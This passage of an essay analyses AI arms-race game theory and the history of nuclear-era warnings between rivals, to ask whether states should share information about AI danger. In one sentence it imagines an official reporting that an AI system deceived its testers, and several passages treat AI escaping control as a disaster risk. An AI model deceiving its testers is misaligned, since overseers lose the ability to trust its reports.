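The other conditions depend on China's intentions, and Jervis thought that supporters of the two models were really arguing about intentions. He believed states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know they mean well expect others to know it too, and are surprised when their defensive measures cause alarm. Threatening acts, such as deploying a new weapon, also attract more attention than cooperative ones. He quotes the argument that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms, since at worst it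 would waste some money. That argument ignores the security dilemma, and advocates of an American crash programme make the same mistake if they count only its cost in dollars.

However, growing hostility does not prove that a misunderstanding caused it. Jervis points to the United States and Japan in the 1930s, whose exchange of threats mostly revealed that their aims were incompatible. According to a review of Andrew Kydd's 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd shows that tragic spirals, in which both states would have been content with security, can occur without any errors of reasoning, but that most spirals are probably not tragic. If Kydd is right, a government that sees a rival racing should take seriously the possibility that the rival wants to dominate.

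Jervis advises a government that cannot tell whether its rival is frightened or aggressive to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if it guesses wrong. For AI, that favours limited offers that are easy to withdraw. A six-month delay that ends early unless China matches it would reassure a frightened rival almost as well as an unconditional delay, and would give an aggressive rival much less time to exploit it.

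### How a few committed racers can make everyone race

Jervis thought that spirals arise partly because leaders do not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how rational leaders in a trust game can also fail to achieve joint restraint, even when each side is almost certain that the other would rather hold back.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get zero. A state that holds back while the other builds loses an amount d. A state that builds bears a cost c, and gains a small amount μ if it is the only one to build. The cost c includes political and moral reluctance as well as money, and each state knows its own c but not its rival's. Because c is always less than d, even the most reluctant state would rather build than be the only one without the weapon. A state whose c is less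 than μ builds whatever its rival does, and in the case of AI it would be a committed racer.

An example with invented numbers shows how the fear of committed racers spreads. Let the loss d be 10 and the gain μ be 0.08, and suppose that a government's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1 percent of possible governments are then committed racers. But a government with a cost of, say, 0.15 has a 1 percent chance of facing one and losing 10 if it doesn't race, so it races too. Counting everyone who reasons this way, 2.2 percent of possible governments now race, which is enough to worry governments with slightly higher costs. After five rounds of this reasoning the figure is 11 percent, after ten it is 40 percent, and after fourteen every possible government races. The leaders go through all these rounds in their heads before anyone acts, so the spread takes no time.

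The fear spreads to everyone if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or lower. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. When it holds, a race is certain, however rare committed racers are. It fails if too few governments have costs low enough to pass the fear on. If 1 percent were committed racers and all the others had costs between 4 and 8, the reasoning would stop after the first step, because a 1 percent risk of losing 10 does not justify a cost of 4. Joint restraint would then be possible.

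This result weakens the case for silence, because two governments that never speak can end up racing even if neither wants to and neither has provoked the other. The result also gives the infeasibility view a more plausible basis than the prisoner's dilemma does, since it requires only that the two sides be unsure about each other, not that both prefer racing.

### How talk alone can help

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments exchange messages before they choose. The messages carry no penalty and bind nobody. Every government would like its rival to hold back, so it seems that each should say whatever sounds most peaceful and that neither should believe the other. An arrangement in which tough governments admit they are tough and peaceful ones say they are peaceful does fail, and a race follows whatever they say.

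But a stranger arrangement works, in which governments fall into three groups according to their costs. Very tough ones, including the committed racers, send a conciliatory message and then race anyway. Normal ones, which have the highest costs, send the same message and mean it. Fairly tough ones, in between, send an aggressive message. The outcomes are as follows.

| | Rival is very tough | Rival is fairly tough | Rival is normal |
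|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough** (sounds peaceful) | Both race | Both race | Only the very tough state races |
| **Fairly tough** (sounds aggressive) | Both race | Neither races | Both race |
| **Normal** (sounds peaceful) | Only the rival races | Both race | Neither races |

No government gains by changing its message. A very tough government sounds peaceful because that gives it the best chance of catching a rival unprepared. A normal one sounds peaceful because an aggressive message would usually start a race it wants to avoid. A fairly tough one cares most about matching its rival, so it sounds aggressive, accepting a lower chance of peace in order to be certain what the rival will do next.

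Talks work because they separate the fairly tough governments from those that sound peaceful. Without talks, fairly tough governments fear the committed racers, and other governments fear the fairly tough ones in turn. With talks, a normal government that hears a peaceful message knows it faces either another normal government or a very tough one. If very tough governments are rare enough, it can risk not arming.

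As committed racers become rarer, the chance of a race falls towards zero, but they have to be very rare before it gets close. In the example above, where they make up 1 percent of governments, the equations imply that talks lead both states to hold back about 65 percent of the time. Only one races in 22 percent of cases, and both race in the other 13 percent. If one government in 10,000 were a committed racer, both states would hold back about 95 percent of the time. Even the result with 1 percent is a great improvement on a guaranteed race, and all types of government do better on average than they would without talks.

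Baliga and Sjöström prove that any talks that prevent an otherwise certain arms race must leave normal governments at risk of being cheated, because a committed racer will never reveal itself. They cite the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British fleet but did not intend to comply.

Their result also qualifies the earlier point that a warning is unpersuasive if an insincere government would send the same one. That point holds when every insincere government prefers the same message, but in their model some governments have a reason to say something else, so even statements made without penalty carry information. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, uses a different model, in which threatened states can build arms, seek allies or strike first. There too, diplomatic statements that an adversary can make without penalty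 can change what others believe about its intentions.

The most important assumption for AI is that the gain from racing alone is small. If it is large, most governments are committed racers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and talking beforehand is useless, according to Baliga and Sjöström. A government that believes superintelligence would give its owner lasting supremacy is a committed racer unless it also fears losing control. Telling a rival that the winner takes everything therefore also makes later talks less likely to work.

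Talk can also fail even when all the assumptions hold. Each side may ignore what the other says, and if each expects to be ignored, neither has a reason to do otherwise. In a less successful version of the arrangement, both hold back only about half the time. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, at the same time as its rival. Baliga and Sjöström note that in reality extremists on both sides may dislike talks that reduce tension and may try to wreck them. In AI, companies that profit from a race would have a similar motive.

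### Reassurance by costly signals

Besides talking, a government can show good intentions through costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) examines these signals. Its central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. A state that wants only security and a state that wants to dominate both suffer if they hold back and the other side takes advantage. But the state that wants to dominate also gives up a chance to exploit its rival, so it loses more by holding back.

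*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a two-round version of Kydd's model. A benign state gets 2 if both states cooperate and 1 if only the other cooperates. A hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if only the other does. Either kind gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it alone cooperates. Neither state knows which kind the other is. They play once for small stakes, see what happened, and then play again for the full amounts.

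Suppose each state thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that the other is benign. If they played once for full stakes, a benign state would expect −0.25 from cooperating and 0.25 from refusing, so it would refuse, and two benign states would end up in conflict. Now add a first round at three quarters of the full stakes, and suppose only a state that cooperates in it is trusted afterwards. Over both rounds, a benign state expects about 0.31 from cooperating first and 0.19 from refusing. A hostile state expects about 0.13 from pretending to be benign and 0.38 from taking what it can get immediately. Only benign states therefore cooperate in the first round, which shows whether each state is benign or hostile.

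With these payoffs, the first step has to be worth between half and all of the full stakes. If it is smaller, a hostile state will cooperate in order to cheat later. If it is larger, even a benign state will not take the risk. When trust is lower, the right step is smaller and harder to find. If the chance that the other state is benign is only 10 percent, the first round has to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. Still, some suitable step always exists, which is why Kydd concluded that benign states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start.

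Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The main mechanism worked, in that benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest, but nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, but still far less than the model predicts. When players started with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, pairs of benign players ended up in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Unlike these students, heads of government have advisers and years of experience with each other. But the experiment was designed to give the theory an easy test, so its results are a reason to expect less from reassurance than Kydd does.

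For AI, publishing a statement of safety principles is probably too easy a step to prove anything, and halting all advanced development on trust is too dangerous. Delaying one training run or letting foreign inspectors visit one data centre might be about right. Either would be a bigger sacrifice for a government determined to win than for one that mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe.

Kydd's result depends on dividing the contest into steps like these. If a few months' lead could decide the contest, any first step would be too risky, and there might be no second round to use what the first revealed. The rival must also be able to see that the step was real, which is difficult if a government can announce a pause and keep training in secret. Finally, the result assumes that a state's intentions stay the same between rounds, but Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*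 (1978) that leaders cannot bind their successors.

Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger. During the debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed America was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A country with a comfortable lead in AI is in a better position to make the first offer than one level with its rival, because it can lose a few months and still recover. A country that is behind may be willing to take the same risk only if it believes the leader will not use the time to pull further ahead.

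## What models of races say about sharing information

In Richardson's equations and the reassurance games, a state can fall behind or get cheated, but its own technology never harms it by accident. Models of AI races add this danger by letting each side choose how careful to be. In these models, information about capability (how advanced each side is and how fast it could go) plays a very different role from information about danger (how likely AI is to escape control and how bad that would be). A briefing on AI risk can easily contain both, as when an official explains that a new AI system deceived its testers and also mentions how much of its makers' research it now does.

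### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) describe and extend it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Several teams compete to build an AI that would transform society. Each has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, that reflects its talent and money. Each also chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

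A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e is "enmity", or how bad losing is compared with a disaster. With an enmity of 0.4, losing is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and with an enmity of 1, it is just as bad.

The model has three information conditions. Teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own, or only their own, or everyone's. If they know everyone's, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the winner's safety is:

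s = Δ/e if Δ is less than e, and s = 1 otherwise

With two teams, the leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gives up as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can raise its safety to at most Δ/e. If the enmity e is 0.8 and the lead Δ is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75. If the lead is only 0.2, it chooses 0.25, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster.

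More knowledge can be dangerous because two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut to safety would decide the race, and each cut gives the other team a reason to cut further. Teams that don't know where they stand can't tell whether cutting corners would win. The table shows the model's average risk of disaster for two teams, taken over all the capabilities they might have. A higher μ means that safety slows a team down only a little compared with the typical differences in capability between teams.

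| μ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Every government knows something about its own AI programme, so the realistic change is from the fourth column to the fifth. Telling rivals about each other's capabilities raises the risk in the first row but lowers it in the last, where losing is only half as bad as a disaster.

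However, everyone in the model already knows how dangerous the technology is. The finding that knowledge can raise risk is therefore about capability, and it is a mistake to cite it against warning a rival of the danger. A warning about danger would change enmity, which depends on what the rival thinks each outcome is worth:

e = (winning − losing) / (winning − disaster)

Suppose a rival values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10, so its enmity is 0.5. With μ at 1 and capabilities public, the risk of disaster is 42 percent. If a warning convinces both sides that a disaster would be four times as bad, enmity falls to 0.2 and the risk to 19 percent. If the warning instead convinces them that losing would be as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the risk to 67 percent.

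A government can also lower enmity by promising to share the benefits of winning. Bova and colleagues study such a promise between companies, in which the winner gives part of an enormous profit to good causes. Suppose the winner must give away half, and companies consider this only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls from 1 to about 0.56, and in the second row of the table the risk with public capabilities falls from 67 to 45 percent. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a promise when the competition is most dangerous. But a winner with superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise, and this problem would be worse between states, which have no common court.

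### When revealing capabilities helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research the weaker team sometimes gets lucky. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model through a number m, which they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60 percent of the time when m is 2, 77 percent when m is 6, and 98 percent when m is 20.

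Revealing capabilities then has two opposing effects. States may discover that they are far apart, in which case the weaker one has little to gain from cutting corners and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing. Or they may discover that they are close, and both cut safety drastically to win. Decisiveness determines which effect is larger on average. When m is high, a small cut in safety is very likely to win a close race, so close races are extremely dangerous and the world is safer if states don't know they are in one. When m is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning even a close race, and openness makes the world safer. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous condition once m exceeds about 6.

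Nobody knows what m is for AI, but they suggest that states will believe it is high when they expect rapid progress or are confident they understand how the technology works. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast quite accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent far more on the project. If the same happens with AI, comparing capabilities will become more dangerous as superintelligence gets closer.

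Both states may also run dangerous experiments before either has won. In a model that allows for this, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness matters, because a state that takes precautions slows only itself but makes both safer. This version fits AI better than the original assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since an unfinished system could also escape.

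Models disagree about whether a wide gap between rivals makes a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which the race unfolds over time, found a larger gap more dangerous when enmity was high. A state that dreads losing may gamble because it is far behind. So an American official can't assume that convincing China it has no hope of catching up would make it more careful.

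### Four strategic worlds

Perceived danger matters most in the pause-or-race model of Roussel and colleagues, which has four main quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a disaster would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
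- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how hard it is to predict who will win from their capabilities.

Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. Racing also gives it a head start over a rival that pauses. If q is the chance that the rival would win when both do the same, a state keeps to a joint pause as long as:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

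It stops racing even against a rival that races once:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

For two equal states, q is one half, and the thresholds are as follows.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Winner's advantage (W) | A joint pause is stable from | A joint race is unstable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 1 | C = 0.76 | C = 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | C = 0.81 | C = 5.91 |

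Below the lower threshold, the two states are in Preemption, where the only stable outcome is a race. Between the two thresholds, they are in Trust, where they will pause if each expects the other to. Above the upper threshold, they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause even without trust.

The fourth world, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, requires a gap between the states. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both raced. Once C reaches 1.35, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it has little to gain from extra speed. The laggard joins the pause only once C reaches 3.56, so Subversion occurs between those two values. The gap makes a joint pause harder to reach, since equal states can pause together once C reaches 1.59. But from 3.56 upward, the unequal states can pause without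 trusting each other, whereas equal states need trust until C reaches 8.86.

A state therefore has more reason to pause if it sees more danger, but more reason to race if it is more certain that the technology will work. A state that races alone against an equal wins 68 percent of the time when σ is 0.2 and 82 percent when σ is 0.1, so racing is more tempting at the lower value. A rival that puts C at 1.2 and is quite unsure whether superintelligence is possible, so that σ is 0.2, would keep to a joint pause. A warning that removes its doubts and cuts σ to 0.1 would end the pause, unless the warning also raised C to at least 1.59.

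One weakness of the model is that somebody always wins. σ measures the role of luck in the contest, but Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Although the two are related, a government could be certain that superintelligence is possible and still have no idea who will build it first. The thresholds also depend on the 15 percent risk assigned to racing. If that risk were only 5 percent, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.59 to 2.93.

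The model gives both states the same view of the danger, but a warning might change only the rival's view. Suppose two equal states are in the conditions of the first row, and the state giving the warning puts C at 1. It will race whatever happens. If it persuades the rival to put C at 5, the rival will be willing to pause jointly but not alone, so it will race too. For both to pause, the state giving the warning has to believe it, and the rival has to see that it does.

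Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gained over 30,000 signatures, to the declaration 28 countries signed at that year's Bletchley Park summit, and to the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These are good evidence that more people in public life worry about AI, but weaker evidence that a pause has become more likely. Over the same years, many governments also became convinced that advanced AI was possible and that whoever built it first would gain a great deal, and both beliefs push towards a race.

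### Weighing danger against the prize

A simpler example shows how a warning that increases fear can still lead states to stop holding back. The numbers are invented, except for the 15 percent. Two equally capable states compete for a prize worth V. If both hold back, there is no risk of disaster and each has an even chance of eventually getting the prize. If either races, there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster, in which each state loses C and neither gets the prize. A state that races alone beats its rival 90 percent of the time.

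If both states hold back, the outcome is worth 0.5V to each. Racing alone is worth 0.85 × 0.9 × V − 0.15C, or 0.765V − 0.15C. Joint restraint therefore holds when 0.15C is at least 0.265V, or when C/V is at least about 1.77.

Suppose a rival starts with V at 1 and C at 2. The ratio of C to V is 2, so it holds back. A warning then convinces it that superintelligence is far more powerful than it had thought, and more dangerous, which raises V to 3 and C to 4. The rival is now twice as afraid of a disaster, but the ratio has fallen to 1.33. Holding back is worth 1.5 and racing alone about 1.7, so joint restraint collapses.

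The effect of a warning depends on whether V or C grows by the larger proportion. If the same warning had raised V only to 1.5, the ratio would have risen to 2.67 and restraint would have become more secure. A warning could even lead a rival that would otherwise race to hold back. A rival that starts with both V and C at 1 would race, but if the warning raised V to 3 and C to 6, the rival would hold back as long as it expected the other side to.

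The warning can also change how likely the rival thinks a disaster is, and this has a large effect. If the warning that raised V to 3 and C to 4 had also raised the perceived risk from 15 to 20 percent, the required ratio would have fallen to 1.1, and restraint would have held. At 30 percent, the ratio would have been 0.43. A rival's leaders probably already understand that human extinction would be bad, but they may need evidence that their own engineers could lose control of AI. A government can provide that evidence without discussing how much the winner would gain.

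### Pacing and hidden capabilities

These models let each side choose only once. If the sides can watch each other and respond, knowing more about a rival can have the opposite effect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. The firms are profit-seeking companies, not states, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

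In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the full speed of AI development, 1. As long as neither firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, there is no risk. Beyond that point, both firms face a hazard, or a chance per year that a disaster ends their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Pacing means slowing down to stay level with safety research. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would be as costly as the risks of a race starting level with safety:

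- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain a permanent joint pace.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The first cutoff is what both firms gain each year by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, they prefer to race. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival. As an invented example, suppose that racing for a year raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Then only racing is stable if the hazard is below 5 percent a year, and only pacing is stable if it is above 10 percent. If safety research advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the cutoffs would be 1 and 2 percent.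 Firms give up less by pacing when safety research is faster, which is a good reason to share safety methods even with a rival that isn't worried.

When the hazard is in the middle range, each firm refrains from cheating because its rival would notice and start racing. But AI companies have internal models that outsiders haven't seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a system and deploying it, during which the system stays hidden. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead before its rival can react, and keeps the lead afterwards. A longer delay makes this more tempting, so pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, a hazard of 6 percent a year and a discount rate of 15 percent, the longest delay that allows pacing is about two years. With a hazard of 5.5 percent, it is about one year. If the hazard is in the highest range,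 pacing is stable however long the delay is.

This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result. In their model, a team learns how close its rival is and then makes one irreversible choice, so it can use the information only to decide how much to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can use the information to respond if its rival breaks away. A government worried about both problems could try to reveal whether it is speeding up without revealing exactly how good its best system is. That is difficult because much of the evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

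Even information about whether a rival has stopped can make a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that firms can't restart once they stop, and that each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race until a disaster happens, because stopping first doesn't get the other firm to stop in time. The paper then lets each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. If trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can increase the danger, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

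### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely could lose everything. The chance of this loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

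The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing that behaviour differed from their model, they added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which seems to have played somewhat less safely than the other two.

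Players had roughly double the odds of playing unsafely if their opponent had just done so. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. In one full analysis, players who were a step behind after a round in which both had played safely had about a third higher odds of playing unsafely next (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out what players had done in the first round, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to play unsafely.

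The experiment gives some support to the idea that each side reacts to the other's recklessness, but it offers little evidence about whether to warn a rival. All the participants could see each other's progress and risk throughout, so it did not test the effect of revealing them. An unsafe winner could ruin only itself, whereas the point of a warning about superintelligence is that one side's failure would ruin both. Two players who both played unsafely also earned more per round than two who both played safely, so mutual caution wasn't obviously in their interest.

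### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust game?

The example with V and C also clarifies an old dispute about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. If the other state races, racing is always better in that example, because the disaster may happen anyway. If the other state holds back, racing is still better when C/V is below 1.77, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, but holding back is better when C/V is above 1.77, which makes it a trust game. The warning that lowered C/V from 2 to 1.33 therefore turned a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

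In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust game because its dangers (C) grow with the prize for winning (V). The more decisive the winner's advantage would be, the more reason a losing state has to start a war before the winner finishes, and the more harm an escaped system could do. They conclude that the race is self-defeating.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning would give a decisive advantage. In more recent work with Rendall, they cite analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. They add that a state that feared losing its deterrent, even mistakenly, could be quick to attack in a crisis. If these arguments are right, V is smaller and C larger than advocates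 of a race assume. In the example where restraint collapsed, an extra 5 percent chance of a war as bad as the disaster would be just enough to restore it.

The best reply accepts that the dangers are real but denies that leaders will act on them. States act on the risks they perceive, and a leader who trusts his own engineers may put the risk at 2 percent instead of 15. In the models of Roussel and colleagues, such leaders end up in Preemption if they are nearly level, or in Subversion if one is ahead and only that one is frightened. In Fudenberg and Koh's lowest range of hazards, both sides prefer racing together to pacing together, which is worse still for Katzke and Futerman's argument. That situation is neither a trust game nor a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not help. AI also makes money for its developers long before it becomes superintelligent, so a government that slows down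 gives up money and military uses now to avoid a disaster it may not believe in.

In a trust game, both sides can still race for years if neither expects the other to stop, and an outside observer might not be able to distinguish their behaviour from a prisoner's dilemma. Still, some evidence suggests that the people building AI see themselves in a trust game. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These are the preferences of a trust game, though such statements are easy to make and the speakers run companies, not governments.

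I find Katzke and Futerman's argument convincing about what well-informed states should want, and the reply convincing about what poorly informed ones may do.

The gap between the two is a reason to give warnings, but the timing is difficult. Early on, when nobody knows who will win or whether superintelligence is possible, states give up little by holding back, but few leaders believe in the danger. Later, the danger is easier to demonstrate, but so is the way to build superintelligence, and a state that has just learned it is a few months behind has the strongest reason to cut corners.

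## What happened when states warned rivals, misled them or kept silent

From 1940 to the end of the Cold War, governments had to decide what to tell rivals about atomic bombs, germ weapons, missile defences and the locks that stop soldiers from firing a warhead without permission. They sometimes warned a rival, sometimes deceived it and often said nothing. Archives and officials' recollections make it possible to compare what the rival heard with what it did next. It is harder to work out what the rival would have done anyway, which depends mostly on how much it already knew.

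### The missing articles

For about a year after German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists published freely on it. In 1940 American scientists agreed to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. A Soviet physicist noticed the missing papers, although the Americans had not been thinking of the Soviet Union.

Georgy Flerov and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, Flerov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He wrote first to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet bomb project. That letter included pages of calculations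 and a sketch of an experimental bomb, according to the American Nuclear Museum. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin.

This story is often cited to show that secrecy attracts attention, and it does, since Flerov was right about what the gap in the journals meant. But it is weak evidence that the silence caused the Soviet bomb programme, because Moscow had better sources. From the autumn of 1941, spies in London passed on British reports about how to build a bomb. In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service released papers on atomic espionage between 1941 and 1946, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* calls the amount of detail in them extraordinary.

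Two Soviet physicists in Ukraine also proposed building an atomic bomb and keeping the work secret, without knowing that Western scientists were doing the same. A digital archive at the University of Maryland describes them as the first Soviet scientists to set out a method. Officials found the proposal unconvincing, and the inventions department did not decide to issue the physicists a certificate until after the Americans had exploded a bomb.

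The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, credits scientists' appeals and spies' reports with persuading Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943. The spies probably mattered more, since the army recalled Flerov from the front only in 1943, as intelligence confirmed what he had suspected. Even then the programme stayed small. In September 1944 Kurchatov was still pleading for support from Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom Stalin had put in charge. Three years of detailed intelligence about a rival's bomb had not been enough to start a crash programme, so a gap in some journals is unlikely to have been enough.

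Silence may have achieved more against Germany. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work well in a reactor. Walther Bothe, in Germany, got the wrong answer from his own measurement, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because German officials also thought that pure graphite would be too expensive. Still, Szilard's silence kept a useful measurement from the Germans, although the same policy did not hide American interest in the subject from Flerov. A government that kept quiet about AI might likewise conceal a particular method, but probably not the fact that it takes the technology seriously.

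### Bohr's plea and Stimson's memorandum

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited the American atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. He came to believe that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the project before they finished the bomb, and propose talks on international control without explaining how to build it. Bohr thought that if the Soviets learned about the bomb only when it exploded, they would assume their allies meant to threaten them with it.

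Bohr put this to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. Churchill was hostile and Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but in September the two leaders signed a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that rejected the idea. They also asked for enquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Stalin's spies had already told him most of what Churchill and Roosevelt were refusing to tell him about the bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, handed over a description of the plutonium bomb. But Stalin never received the offer of talks, the part of Bohr's plan that might have reassured him.

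At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, President Truman casually mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little interest, but Marshal Zhukov recalled in his memoirs that Stalin spoke afterwards of getting Kurchatov to speed up. If Zhukov's memory is reliable, this is one of the few cases in which a leader heard about a technology from a rival and immediately talked of going faster. But Truman had in effect told Stalin that America was ahead, without warning him of a shared danger or offering him anything.

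The Soviet bomb project accelerated most after the Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria and gave the project enormous resources. He had known for years that a bomb was probably possible, but he made it a top priority only after one had destroyed a city. This fits Gwern's point about AI that a working system is much better evidence than a warning.

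On 11 September 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, revived a version of Bohr's idea in a memorandum to Truman. He wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", and he wanted the United States to approach the Soviet Union directly, with British support, and offer an agreement to limit the bomb as a weapon and develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The United States might stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. Stimson thought the Soviets would get the bomb within four to twenty years whatever the United States did, so what mattered was how they would feel about the United States by then.

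Truman's cabinet was divided when it discussed the proposal ten days later. The administration eventually took the problem to the United Nations, although Stimson had warned that the Soviets would not take seriously an approach made through an international body. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan there in June 1946. It would have let the United States keep its bombs until an inspection system was working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Stimson's memorandum.

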